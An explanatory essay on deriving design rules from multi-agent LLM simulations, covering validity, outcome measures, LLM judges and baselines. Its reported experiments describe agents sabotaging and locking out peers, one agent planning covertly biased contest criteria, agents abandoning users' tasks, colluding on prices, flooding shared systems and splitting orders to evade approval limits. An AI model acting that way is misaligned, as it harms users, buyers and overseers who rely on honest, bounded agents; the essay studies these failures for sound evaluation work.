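# From Multi-Agent Simulations to Deployment Design Rules: Measurement Choices and Their Pitfalls

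## Simulations, deployments and design rules

A multi-agent simulation is a controlled, at least partly artificial environment in which several AI agents act and affect one another. An agent here is a large language model (LLM) with instructions, memory and tools that takes actions over several steps. It may read a request, query a database, write to another agent and place an order. Researchers run these simulations to learn whether agents divide work well, collude, or pass errors to one another. Deployment means using agents on real tasks, with real users, systems and consequences. The deployer is the organisation that configures the agents and puts them to use.

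Deployers look to this research to learn how many agents a system should have, who may send messages to whom and who assigns or checks the work (the coordination structure), and when a human must approve an action. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a human resources agent that processes new hires and must coordinate with agents in IT and finance. Each agent may work well alone while the group fails, because some errors arise only in the exchanges between them. Tests of single agents will miss those errors, so developers simulate the group.

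The result that teams with a checker did better supports the rule "add a checker" only if six separate premises hold. The result can be sound even if one of those premises is false.

### What a simulation contains and what a run produces

Reid and colleagues list four components. The environment is what the agents observe and act on, and it changes in response to their actions. Its builders may program it from knowledge of the field or have another language model narrate it. The agents each have a model, instructions, tools and memory. The infrastructure is the set of channels and shared databases they use to communicate. The controls are the guardrails, access limits and monitoring that constrain them. An experimenter can vary any of these components and hold the rest fixed, for instance by adding agents, cutting a channel or planting an agent that malfunctions.

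In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer uses three agents to buy spare parts. One collects quotes, another compares them with stock and budget, and a third places the orders. Engineers run a simulation with artificial suppliers and an artificial ordering system to find out whether a fourth agent, which checks every order above €5,000 against the budget, would keep spending down.

A run is one complete execution of the simulation from its starting state. Its record contains the state of the environment at each step, a log of every action, the messages between agents, their stored memory and written reasoning, and operating figures such as response times. These traces differ in what they can prove. The order log shows what the team ordered, but an agent's written reasons may not match the computation that led to the order. The engineers use the record to compute an outcome measure, the quantity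 they take to show how well the run went. In this example, the measure is whether the team exceeded its budget.

A single run is weak evidence, because agents behave partly at random and each message affects what follows. So the engineers run the team fifty times without the checker. The team overspends in nine of those runs, compared with four when the checker is included.

### Agents as the system and agents as stand-ins for people

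The simulated purchasing agents are the ones the manufacturer plans to deploy, and only their surroundings are artificial. Other simulations use agents in place of people. A researcher might give fifty agents the roles of shoppers, voters or employees and treat their behaviour as evidence of what people would do. The two kinds of simulation need different validation, even though their software may look much the same.

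When the deployed system consists of the agents themselves, engineers can use identical agents in simulation and deployment. Reid and colleagues advise doing so, and point out that anyone who rewords an agent's instructions or gives it a new tool is in effect testing a different agent. The simulated environment, including its suppliers, workload and data, may still not resemble the real one closely enough for the question at hand. Adding detail does not always help, because a more complex simulation can look more like real systems in general but be harder to calibrate to any particular one.

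When agents stand in for people, such as shoppers, researchers need to compare them with data on how people behaved in the same situation, because no choice of model or instructions makes an agent identical to a person. The agents should match people's average behavior, the variation between individuals, and the response to a change such as a higher price. A match on one question is only weak evidence that the agents will match people on another, and the comparison needs to be repeated for each new version of the model.

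Many tests combine the two uses. Developers of a customer-service agent often test it on a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. Because this test pairs the real agent with a simulated customer, it needs both kinds of validation. The same holds for the purchasing team if its artificial suppliers are language models that play human sales staff. Any result about haggling then depends on whether those models haggle as sales staff do.

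### What a design rule is

A design rule specifies how deployers should configure a system in given conditions to get a given outcome, and why. The form comes from management research. Van Aken (2004), in *Management Research Based on the Paradigm of the Design Sciences*, contrasted explanatory sciences such as physics and sociology with design sciences such as medicine and engineering, and argued that management scholars should also produce rules of the kind he called technological rules. He gave the logic of such a rule, which he took from Bunge, in a published conversation, *Management as a Design Science Mindful of Art and Surprise* (Huff, Tranfield and van Aken, 2006): if you want to achieve Y in setting Z, do something like X.

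Van Aken required a design rule to be field-tested, meaning that people know it works in certain settings, and grounded, meaning that they know the mechanism by which it works. The title of his 2001 working paper, *Management research based on the paradigm of the design sciences*, has only "tested", while the 2004 title has "field-tested". The difference matters for simulations because they test rules outside the field. A rule that has passed only in simulation has not met van Aken's standard, however many runs it has passed. Even a rule that meets the standard is, in his view, a tested option rather than a prescription, because the result also depends on how well practitioners adapt it to their own case and carry it out.

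Denyer, Tranfield and van Aken (2008), in *Developing design propositions through research synthesis*, divided the rule into context, intervention, mechanism and outcome. Costa, Soares and Sousa, in *Exploring the CIMO-logic in the design of collaborative networks*, write the general form as

(C, O) → (I, M)

and read it as: to achieve outcome O in context C, enact intervention I to trigger mechanism M. They add that real cases are fuzzier, and that I might trigger M or is probably a good way to O. The order of the letters deserves attention. An experimenter fixes the context and the intervention and then observes the outcome. A deployer starts from the context and the outcome that it wants, and needs to know what to do. Turning the result round in this way brings in questions that the experiment never had to face, such as whether something cheaper would do as well.

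The four parts are also easy to mix up. Costa and colleagues wrote the same six propositions for a business association's digital platform in two ways. In one version, a digital market observatory is the intervention and information sharing is the mechanism. In the other, information sharing is the outcome and the observatory is part of the mechanism, as a "technical instrument". For the purchasing team, "add a checker, because checking reduces overspending" has the four-part form but no mechanism. "Because the checker sees the running total and stops duplicate orders" gives a mechanism, and the engineers can use the logs to test whether it is true.

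Deployers can confuse design rules with other kinds of statement that resemble them. Jelinek, Romme and Boland (2008) explain part of the difference in *Organization Studies as a Science for Design*, where they say that scientists ask whether a proposition is true, while designers ask whether something will work better. The table adds guidelines and requirements, using the purchasing team as the example.

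| Statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | The team overspent in 9 of 50 runs without a checker and in 4 of 50 with one. | A repeat of the experiment with a different result |
| Guideline | Audit agents' spending regularly. | Very little, since it names no conditions and promises no measurable effect |
| Requirement | No order above €5,000 leaves the system without a logged approval. | Nothing in the way of evidence: an order without approval breaches it and does not refute it |
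| Design rule | Where purchasing agents share one budget and can commit money unsupervised, have a separate agent check each order above €5,000 against the running total, so that the team stays within budget, because the check stops duplicate orders. | A deployment that meets the conditions, follows the instruction and overspends as before |

A design rule can become a requirement when a company writes it into its specifications. Engineers will then follow it whether or not anyone remembers the evidence for it.

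Design rules also come from consulting experts. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, offers 24 guidelines. Each states an action in a few words, such as "Periodically audit human-LLM teams", followed by strategies for carrying it out. The researchers began with a workshop of 15 experts on human-AI teamwork. They then drew 481 overlapping design recommendations from 93 empirical papers, merged them with the workshop's ideas into 27 guidelines, and cut these to 24 after a study with ten more experts. Each of the ten read about a mishap between a person and an agent, used the guidelines to think of actions that might have prevented it, and rated the guidelines for relevance and clarity.

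This procedure handles some things better than simulations do. It covers the organisation around the agents, including training and audits, and it revealed a limit on the guidelines' scope. The experts found the guidelines relevant to coding and legal work but doubted that some of them were relevant to a travel assistant, which a customer might use only once. Because the study did not compare teams that followed the guidelines with teams that did not, its ratings are evidence that experts find the advice sensible, but not that it works.

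Consultation also involves turning findings into rules. When a paper in the review reported results but made no recommendation, Yurrita and colleagues wrote one themselves. For example, they turned a qualitative finding that AI characters should have emotional intelligence into a recommendation to embed it in them. Experts in the later study questioned whether giving agents emotional intelligence was desirable, and the words "when appropriate" were added to the guideline on adapting to people's emotional needs.

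### Three kinds of finding

Some simulation studies show that something can happen, and a single run is enough for this. If purchasing agents once split a large order to stay under an approval limit, agents with that model and those instructions are capable of it. Red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail, is an efficient way to obtain such findings. However, fifty runs without a split order do not show that the agents will never split one. Reid and colleagues follow the risk-management standard ISO 31000, in which risk identification covers what could happen and a later stage, risk analysis, covers how likely it is. A deployer who knows only that a failure is possible has reason to watch for it, and perhaps to add a safeguard if that takes little effort, but has no reason yet to prefer one design to another, since both may permit the failure.

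Other studies show that design A does better than design B. They need a baseline, the alternative to which researchers compare a design, and they need to treat both designs alike. Such a comparison can be right even if the simulation is quite unrealistic. If the simulated suppliers send clearer quotes than real ones do, both purchasing teams may overspend less than they would in reality, but the simulation may still rank them correctly. The ranking may be wrong if one design's only advantage is that it catches misleading quotes, because that advantage won't show when the simulated suppliers are honest.

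The third kind of finding is a rate, such as the team overspending in 8% of runs. Rates depend most on how closely the simulated environment matches the deployment. The mix of routine and awkward requests, and of quiet and busy days, has to be the same, because a different mix gives a different rate. Red teamers choose hard cases on purpose, so the share of their attempts that succeed doesn't estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the simulation's limits. Deployers still need rates, because whether a checker is worth its cost depends on how much overspending there is to prevent.

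Most design rules tell a deployer to choose one configuration over another, so they must be based on a comparison. Observing that agents can collude, for example, does not show that any particular change to the system would stop them.

### Six premises between a finding and a rule

Validity is the extent to which an assessment supports the conclusions drawn from it. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds. Content validity is the extent to which the simulated scenarios cover the situations that matter. Criterion validity is agreement with a trusted standard, such as later results in deployment. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users think it measures. For example, a count of messages that express agreement may be a poor measure of coordination. External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the original setting. An agent that is greedy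 in a prisoner's dilemma may not be greedy in a real negotiation over resources. Consequential validity concerns the real-world effects of acting on the assessment, including when its assumptions are wrong.

Their list leaves out internal validity, which comparisons between designs require. Internal validity is the degree to which the feature the experimenter varied caused the observed difference.

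The argument from the manufacturer's result to the rule in the table needs all of the following to be true.

1. The measure captures what the deployer cares about. This is a matter of construct validity. The engineers counted the runs in which the team exceeded its budget. A team that orders nothing never exceeds its budget, and the factory stops for want of parts.

2. The varied feature caused the difference. Suppose that the checking agent came with a table of running totals, which the other team lacked. Perhaps the ordering agent would have done just as well with the table and no checker. Internal validity fails here, although the figures are correct.

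3. The difference exceeds the variation between runs. Two identical teams that each overspend in 13% of runs would differ by five or more runs out of fifty in nearly one comparison in five. Nine against four is therefore weak evidence.

4. The difference is not a set-up artefact, a result that comes from the way someone built or prompted the simulation and that would vanish under an equally reasonable construction. Say that the artificial suppliers repeat their quote whenever an agent asks for confirmation, and the ordering agent takes the repeat for a new offer and orders twice. The checker really does stop the duplicates. If the builders had numbered the quotes, there would have been none to stop.

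5. The conditions on which the result depends hold in the deployment. In the simulation the budget updates after every order. The company's real system updates overnight, so the checker would spend the day comparing orders with yesterday's total. This is a failure of external validity. A careful rule guards against it with scope conditions, stated circumstances outside which nobody claims that the rule holds.

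6. Someone has shown that the recommended action itself helps, at an acceptable cost. The engineers tested a checking agent. If the company trusts people more and writes a human approver into the rule, it recommends something that nobody has tried, and the approver may wave orders through or take two days over each. Agents may also adapt to the new control. In an illustrative scenario from Reid and colleagues, one agent begins to require the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and another responds by splitting large orders into purchases of $9,999.

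The engineers can return to the simulation to try another measure, give both teams the table, add runs or number the quotes. They could also simulate a budget that updates overnight, but they have to look at the company's own system to learn that the real budget does so. They also have to try the rule there to learn how the company's approvers behave. This is part of the case for testing in stages, from simulation through a limited pilot to full use.

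## Choosing the outcome to measure

The first of the six premises is that the measure captures what the deployer cares about. This premise fails if a purchasing team can score well by ordering nothing. Published tests of agents have had the same flaw. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The test compares the database at the end of a task with the expected one, so an agent that does nothing passes whenever the database should stay unchanged.

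Testing an idle agent will reveal that flaw. A problem is harder to notice when the agents are active and the measure improves for a reason nobody anticipated.

### Merged code and shared code

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes one such case. Anthropic directed swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the agents shared a forum and a code repository. Each swarm ran for 12 hours. Anthropic tried five of its Claude models and three sets of instructions. It either told the agents to form teams, prescribed the teams, or made one agent chief executive.

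One measure of coordination was the fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged. In swarms of 80, agents on the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs. Judged by merging alone, the newer agents coordinate much better.

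The other measure was code sharing. For each file that an agent worked on, Anthropic computed the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged over the agent's files, giving more weight to those in which the agent had written more. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files, and it had few conflicts because it hardly worked with anyone. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge fraction with relatively high code sharing, and even its sharing was low in absolute terms.

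Neither number is much use without the other. Agents that never touch each other's files can merge everything, while those that work in the same files may share a lot of code but merge little of it. Separate files are also a sensible way to divide work whose parts are independent, so low sharing is not necessarily a fault.

Even together, the two numbers do not measure how good the games were. All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. Because every design failed, we can't tell from this experiment whether swarms that share more code build better games. For the same reason, the experiment is weak evidence about the three sets of instructions, which made little difference in Anthropic's results.

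### How a run ended and what happened before

In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents conflicting instructions. Three agents running on the same model had four hours to rewrite one shared Python program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended: by force, when an agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; by truce, when all agreed to a settlement; or not at all.

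Mythos 5 did extremely well on this measure, with 98% of its runs ending in truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A company whose agents might get in each other's way would choose Mythos 5.

However, the word "truce" covers very different runs. Agents on every model sabotaged each other's work. Some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 counted as truces even though one agent ended the conflict by force and later reversed what it had done. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several episodes with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest between the finished programs, and the losers gave up the job their users had given them. In one such episode, an agent discussed in its written reasoning how to propose criteria that looked neutral but would favour its own program.

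Counting completed instructions would not fix this. The three users wanted incompatible things, so at least two had to be disappointed, and the count would reward an agent that won by force. A deployer probably cares more about whether a person with authority made the choice, and how much damage the agents did first. Measuring this requires recording separately whether each run involved any sabotage or lockout, how long the conflict lasted, and whether the agents told a human before or after settling it. Anthropic recorded the time to settlement, and runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but two hours of sabotage on a company's live systems could be expensive however the conflict ended.

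### Trusting a source too much or too little

Anthropic also tested how agents weigh what other agents tell them, in two experiments that reward opposite habits.

In the first, an agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it cannot see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and their reports overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent that a source may be unreliable, so it can find the liar only by noticing contradictions. Anthropic scored the agents against two simple policies: averaging all the reports, and dropping the liar's reports once two other scouts had contradicted them. Newer models scored closer to the second policy. As the scout lied more often, route-choice accuracy stayed near 85% for agents running on Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for those running on the Sonnet models.

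The second experiment uses "hidden profiles", a design familiar from research on human groups. Four agents discuss two options, such as two investments, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each show that the other is better. To choose correctly, an agent has to recognise that its own information matters, and the others have to believe it. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with other models. Random voting would produce such a majority 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the groups' errors came from the discussion.

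Telling agents to disregard any claim that no other agent can confirm should help against the lying scout. It would do harm in the hidden-profile test, where no other agent can confirm the decisive fact. Telling agents to give lone dissenters extra weight would have the opposite effects. A deployer who ran only one of the tests could adopt the instruction that raised its score without knowing that the agents had become worse at something else.

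Anthropic argues that making agents more or less trusting to fix one of these failures will worsen the other, but it did not test this by varying how trusting the agents were and measuring both results. Agents running on Mythos 5 did well in both experiments, so one model can have both abilities. The effect of a particular instruction on either ability is still unknown, but a deployer can measure it by running both tests with and without the instruction.

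### Completed tasks and the response of the whole system

Agents can complete most of what they attempt while the system they form responds unexpectedly. The preprint *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) measured both. The researchers put 100 agents in an economy modelled on the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and a ledger that accounted for every rupee. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to one another, and some owned businesses whose prices and wages they could set. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks. The researchers varied tourist arrivals from 0.5 to 6 an hour.

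Business revenue was 4.62 times higher in the busiest condition than in the quietest. The ledger showed that this was because 1.50 times as many businesses traded and each took in 3.07 times as much. Total wages were only 1.03 times as high, a difference well within chance, so they fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. Owners changed the prices of about 0.3% of the 3,981 items on their menus, however many tourists came. In a separate test, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents, who still held 96.7% of the money at the end of the run. By two estimates, they had spent 3% to 4% of it, compared with the 20% to 50% typical of human households.

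A count of completed tasks would have missed all this, because the agents' economic actions succeeded about 96% of the time. A single success rate for all actions would have hidden how often invitations to talk failed, which was 97.2% of the time with one model and 94.8% with another. Together with two other social actions, invitations made up 79.6% of all failed actions. The most common reason was a cap the builders had set on the number of conversations, so the failures are weak evidence about the agents' social abilities. A more informative result is that the agents kept sending invitations after receiving the same plain error message thousands of times.

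Regmi and colleagues qualify the result on wages and prices. Agents used the price-setting action only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions, and the town's menu prices were sticky by design. They have not separated these two causes. They propose a test that could refute their account, which is to remind owners that they may raise wages and see whether wages then follow revenue, but they did not run it. They planned 30 runs per condition and completed nine, all on one map. Replacing the model changed every outcome they measured. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economic outcomes, but with only six matched runs, a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

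One conclusion also changed with the length of the run. After two weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964, which suggests that ranks barely change. It fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, although only four runs lasted 12 weeks and only one lasted 26. A deployer who plans to run agents for months should therefore be wary of any outcome measured after only days.

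Whether flat wages are a failure depends on what the agents are used for. If they stand in for shopkeepers and workers, the test is whether real wages would have risen. A company that wants agents to run its shops may be pleased that revenue rose and wages did not, but its employees and the town council may disagree. The simulation can measure both revenue and wages, but the deployer has to decide whose outcome the rule is meant to improve.

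### Language models as judges

A program can compute revenue or spending from the records of a run, but it cannot easily detect whether one agent withheld a fact that another needed. To check for that, researchers read the messages themselves or use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores what the agents did.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a set of labels for this purpose, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts studied 150 records of runs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as agents that repeat steps; misalignment between agents, such as withheld information; and poor checking of the result. Three experts then independently labelled the same records in rounds of five, discussing their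 disagreements and revising the definitions after each round. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The score of 0.88 comes from people who had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements over 15 records. People can therefore apply the definitions consistently, though newcomers might agree less. On two systems from outside the original set, human annotators reached 0.79.

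Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 model as the judge and gave it the definitions and some labelled examples. It matched the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that a judge labelling at random in the right proportions would still match the experts on about 74% of labels, because most kinds of failure are absent from most records. The judge found 77% of the failures that the experts had found. Without the examples, it found 62% and its kappa was 0.58, so a published agreement figure applies only to the model and prompt that produced it.

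Other researchers have had mixed results. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, used MAST and checked 40 records by hand. The judge's main label matched the human label in 87.5% of them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested whether off-the-shelf models could label whole debates between agents. The models sometimes identified broad categories but struggled with specific errors, particularly in deciding whether a later reply had corrected an earlier mistake. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, judges given the same inputs and definitions disagreed about the specific causes of failure. A rule that depends only on whether runs failed is therefore better supported than one that depends on a judge's account of which agent caused the failure.

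Replacing the judge with a fixed rule makes the scores consistent, but not necessarily right. Caban gives the example of a program that checks whether an answer about the capital of France contains the word "Paris", which will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time. He also cites a study in which two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. Agreement with them was 0.049 for text-matching checks, 0.567 for a single LLM judge, and 0.432 for a panel of three judges.

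### Correcting for a judge's errors

When researchers know how often a judge errs, they can correct a rate that it produces. They need a calibration set, which is a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. From it they estimate the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, the share of sound runs that it passes. The judge flags some real failures and some sound runs, so

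observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of the purchasing team's runs as failures. The true failure rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or 6.7%. In 1,000 runs, about 67 would be real failures. The judge would flag 53 of them and 47 sound runs, so almost half of its alarms would be false, even though it passes 95% of sound runs.

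This judge overstates failure rates below 20% and understates rates above that. A design that never failed would still have a reported failure rate of 5%. The judge also makes designs look more alike than they are. If a checker cut the true failure rate from 10% to 2%, the judge would report a fall from 12.5% to 6.5%.

The corrected figure is uncertain because it relies on a limited number of human-labelled runs. If the 10% comes from 1,000 runs and the calibration set has 100 failed runs and 100 sound ones, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend extends from 0 to about 12%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the specificity. When failures are rare, extra human labels are more useful on sound runs than on failed ones, although engineers may be more inclined to study the failures. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first and using the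 results to decide how to divide the remaining labels.

Comparisons between designs need more care, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. For example, suppose the purchasing team fails in 10% of runs with or without the checker, but the checker writes "verified" on each order, which lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.50. The judge then flags 12.5% of runs without the checker and 9.5% with it. If the engineers correct both figures using the sensitivity they measured without the checker, they get failure rates of 10% and 6%, so the checker seems to prevent 40% of failures when it prevents none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against this practice. It recommends that researchers justify any calibration shared between models and report how much the judge's quality differs between them. The same precaution makes sense for comparing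 two designs. The engineers could label a sample of runs from each team, or remove the checker's remarks before the judge reads the record.

### Errors at several stages of an evaluation

The judge is only one place where an evaluation can go wrong. Caban distinguishes three: the tasks may not represent the ability in question, the simulated users may not behave like real ones, and the judge may mislabel the results. He gives each stage a validity between 0 and 1 and proposes that

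V(total) ≤ V(tasks) × V(simulated users) × V(judge)

An evaluation that loses 30%, 20% and 25% of its validity at the three stages would keep at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% of it, even though no single stage loses more than 30%.

Caban calls the formula a heuristic, not a theorem. It assumes that failures at the three stages are independent. He thinks the result is too optimistic when models from one provider write the tasks, play the users and judge the results, because they may share biases that none of the separate checks would detect. But dependence can also make the true figure higher than the product. If each validity is the share of test cases that a stage handles properly, 70% of cases survive all three stages when the failures fall on the same cases, and 25% survive when they all fall on different cases. The product lies between these figures, so it is not an upper limit. Caban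 also defines the first validity as an overlap between sets of tasks and the other two as measures of agreement, so the three numbers are different kinds of quantity.

Caban could not compute the total for any of the five benchmark configurations he examined. Three of the four benchmarks score agents with a fixed rule, so there is no agreement between raters to measure. The fourth relies partly on an LLM judge, and nobody had published a comparison of that judge with human raters. His survey of 55 papers on evaluation gives firmer support to the general worry, since 26 of them reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to illustrate different problems, however, so the proportion does not describe the whole field.

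The formula is more useful as a checklist than as a calculation. Caban also gives minimum values for Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. The last two are his own proposals. If kappa is read loosely on the same scale, the MAST judge's 0.77 would be high enough for studying how teams fail but not for approving a team for use.

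### Choosing a small set of measures

A deployer can guard against most of these problems with four kinds of measure. The table applies them to the purchasing team and its proposed checker.

| Kind of measure | For the purchasing team | What it would miss alone |
|---|---|---|
| System outcome | Share of runs in which the team stays within budget and the factory has the parts it needs | Why the checker helped, and what it cost |
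| Process | Duplicate orders stopped; sound orders wrongly blocked | Whether the factory was any better off |
| Cost | Computing costs, delay per order, minutes of staff time | Whether the result was worth paying for |
| Harm to outsiders | Orders cancelled after a supplier has shipped; load on systems that other teams use | Any benefit to the manufacturer |

The decision to adopt the design should depend on the system outcome. Here that outcome combines two conditions, so that a team that does nothing fails. It is best computed from the state of the environment, such as the order log and the stock, with LLM judges used only for what can't be determined without reading the messages.

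The process measure should follow the mechanism that the rule names, which here means counting duplicate orders. A better test is to change the process and check whether the outcome changes too. Cemri and colleagues found that an agent in ChatDev, a simulated software company, was ending conversations without the chief executive agent's consent. When they gave the chief executive the final say, the task success rate rose by 9.4%. Some process measures cannot be used to compare designs. *Ask Your Advisor* points out that several of MAST's failures can occur only where agents communicate, so a system without messages will have none of them, however badly it works.

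Studies should report the resources a team uses alongside the outcome, because a larger team usually does more work of every kind. For example, in Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities, the swarm that found more of them also processed about four times as much text.

Harm to outsiders is the easiest outcome to leave out, because the people harmed seldom commission the simulation. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods in competition, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. The sellers would count as successful if only their profits were measured, so detecting the problem requires measuring what buyers pay. Outsiders can also be other users of a shared system. When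 Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, they flooded it with requests, in one run making 2.4 million to get 117 jobs accepted.

Before the first run, the engineers should write down which measure they will use to choose a design, and how much worse the other measures may get before they reject it. They might accept a checker that halves overspending if it delays orders by no more than an hour and blocks fewer than one sound order in a hundred. Limits set after the results are in tend to fit the design people already like. Regmi and colleagues fixed in advance the minimum number of tourist arrivals for a run to be accepted. For one condition the minimum came to 56.5, and they excluded a run with 56 arrivals although it had passed every other check.

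## Choosing what to compare against

The second premise is that the checking agent caused the purchasing team to overspend less often. The table of running totals could also explain the difference, and so could the extra work the checker did. The ordering agent might have made fewer mistakes if it had done that much extra work itself by rereading its own orders.

Even if the teams differ in nothing else, the result applies only to the alternative the engineers chose, so the company cannot use it to decide whether it needs a team at all.

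### Possible baselines

The simplest alternative to a team is a single agent with all the tools. It keeps the whole task in one memory, whereas agents in a team must share what they know through messages and lose some of it. A single agent can also check and correct its own work, and a fair test lets it do so.

Another baseline is a group of independent agents that attempt the same task in parallel without exchanging messages. A final step then combines their answers. For example, three purchasing agents could each draft an order, and a program could send the version that two of them agree on. If the independent agents do as well as the team, the team's benefit came from making several attempts and not from communicating.

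A human team is the right baseline if the company is deciding whether agents should take over work from people. That team needs the same information and deadlines as the agents. Comparing the agents' simulated orders with last year's real orders would mix the effect of the agents with that of the artificial suppliers. The engineers would do better to have the company's buyers work in the simulation.

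Simulations also allow comparison with a known optimum. Engineers who set the artificial suppliers' prices can compute the cheapest way to buy the parts. They can then see how much room for improvement is left, but not which design to choose.

The last candidate is current practice, which might be two clerks with a spreadsheet. It matters most to a company considering a switch, but researchers often leave it out because it differs from one company to the next. It can also be hard to beat. If the checker helps by stopping duplicate orders, a few lines of code that refuse a second order for the same part might do the same job without an agent.

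### Three ways to make a comparison fair

Two designs rarely cost the same to run. Researchers can give both the same number of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write, which providers charge for), give both the same budget, or run each as a company would deploy it. These choices can lead to different conclusions. In the invented figures below, a cheaper model costs $2 per million tokens and a better one costs $8. Each percentage is the share of orders that a design handles correctly.

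| What is equal | Single agent | Team | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens: 40,000 per order, both on the cheaper model | 87% | 88% | Does dividing the work help, apart from the extra computing? |
| Money: $0.08 per order | 91% (better model, 10,000 tokens) | 88% (cheaper model, 40,000 tokens) | What should a fixed budget buy? |
| Neither: each as the company would run it | 80% (cheaper model, 10,000 tokens) | 88% (cheaper model, 40,000 tokens) | What will change if the company switches? |

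The team is the same in every row, and only the baseline changes. Dividing the work adds almost nothing, and the team is worse value for money than one agent on a better model. Switching from the present agent to the team would still raise the success rate by eight points.

A design rule such as "use a team, because the agents check each other" needs more than one of these comparisons. Supporting the reason requires a comparison at equal tokens, since otherwise extra computing could explain the result. Supporting the instruction requires a comparison at equal cost or between the designs as deployed. An equal-cost comparison goes out of date when providers change their prices, and a comparison between deployed designs does not show which part of the change helped.

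### A test of five coordination structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to compare teams with single agents under equal conditions. The researchers, from Google and MIT, released a first version in December 2025 and a longer one in 2026. The longer version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five coordination structures:

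- a single agent;
- independent agents, whose answers a final step combines;
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator hands out work to other agents and reviews what they return;
- a decentralised team, in which every agent can message every other and they debate towards a consensus;
- a hybrid team, which has an orchestrator and also some direct messages between the other agents.

Most of the experiments used teams of three working agents. Four of the benchmarks cover financial analysis questions (Finance-Agent), web research (BrowseComp-Plus), office tasks such as managing a calendar (WorkBench), and making objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft). The longer version adds 20 tasks from each of SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) and Terminal-Bench (command-line work). All structures had the same tools and task prompts.

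Compared with a single agent, the largest relative gain was 80.8%, for a centralised team on Finance-Agent, where the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest relative loss was 70.0%, for independent agents on PlanCraft, where the rate fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. In percentage points, the loss was larger than the gain (40 versus 28).

The choice of baseline can change which design looks best. On PlanCraft, the hybrid team scored 34.6%, which was 39% lower than a single agent but twice as high as independent agents. Anyone who compared only teams would recommend the hybrid. On Finance-Agent, independent agents scored about 55%, a 57% improvement on a single agent. So around 20 of the 28 percentage points that the centralised team gained over a single agent were available without any messages between agents, and the orchestrator accounts for about 8. Kim and colleagues also cite a finding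 by Smit and colleagues that debate between agents does not reliably beat methods such as asking one agent several times and taking its most common answer.

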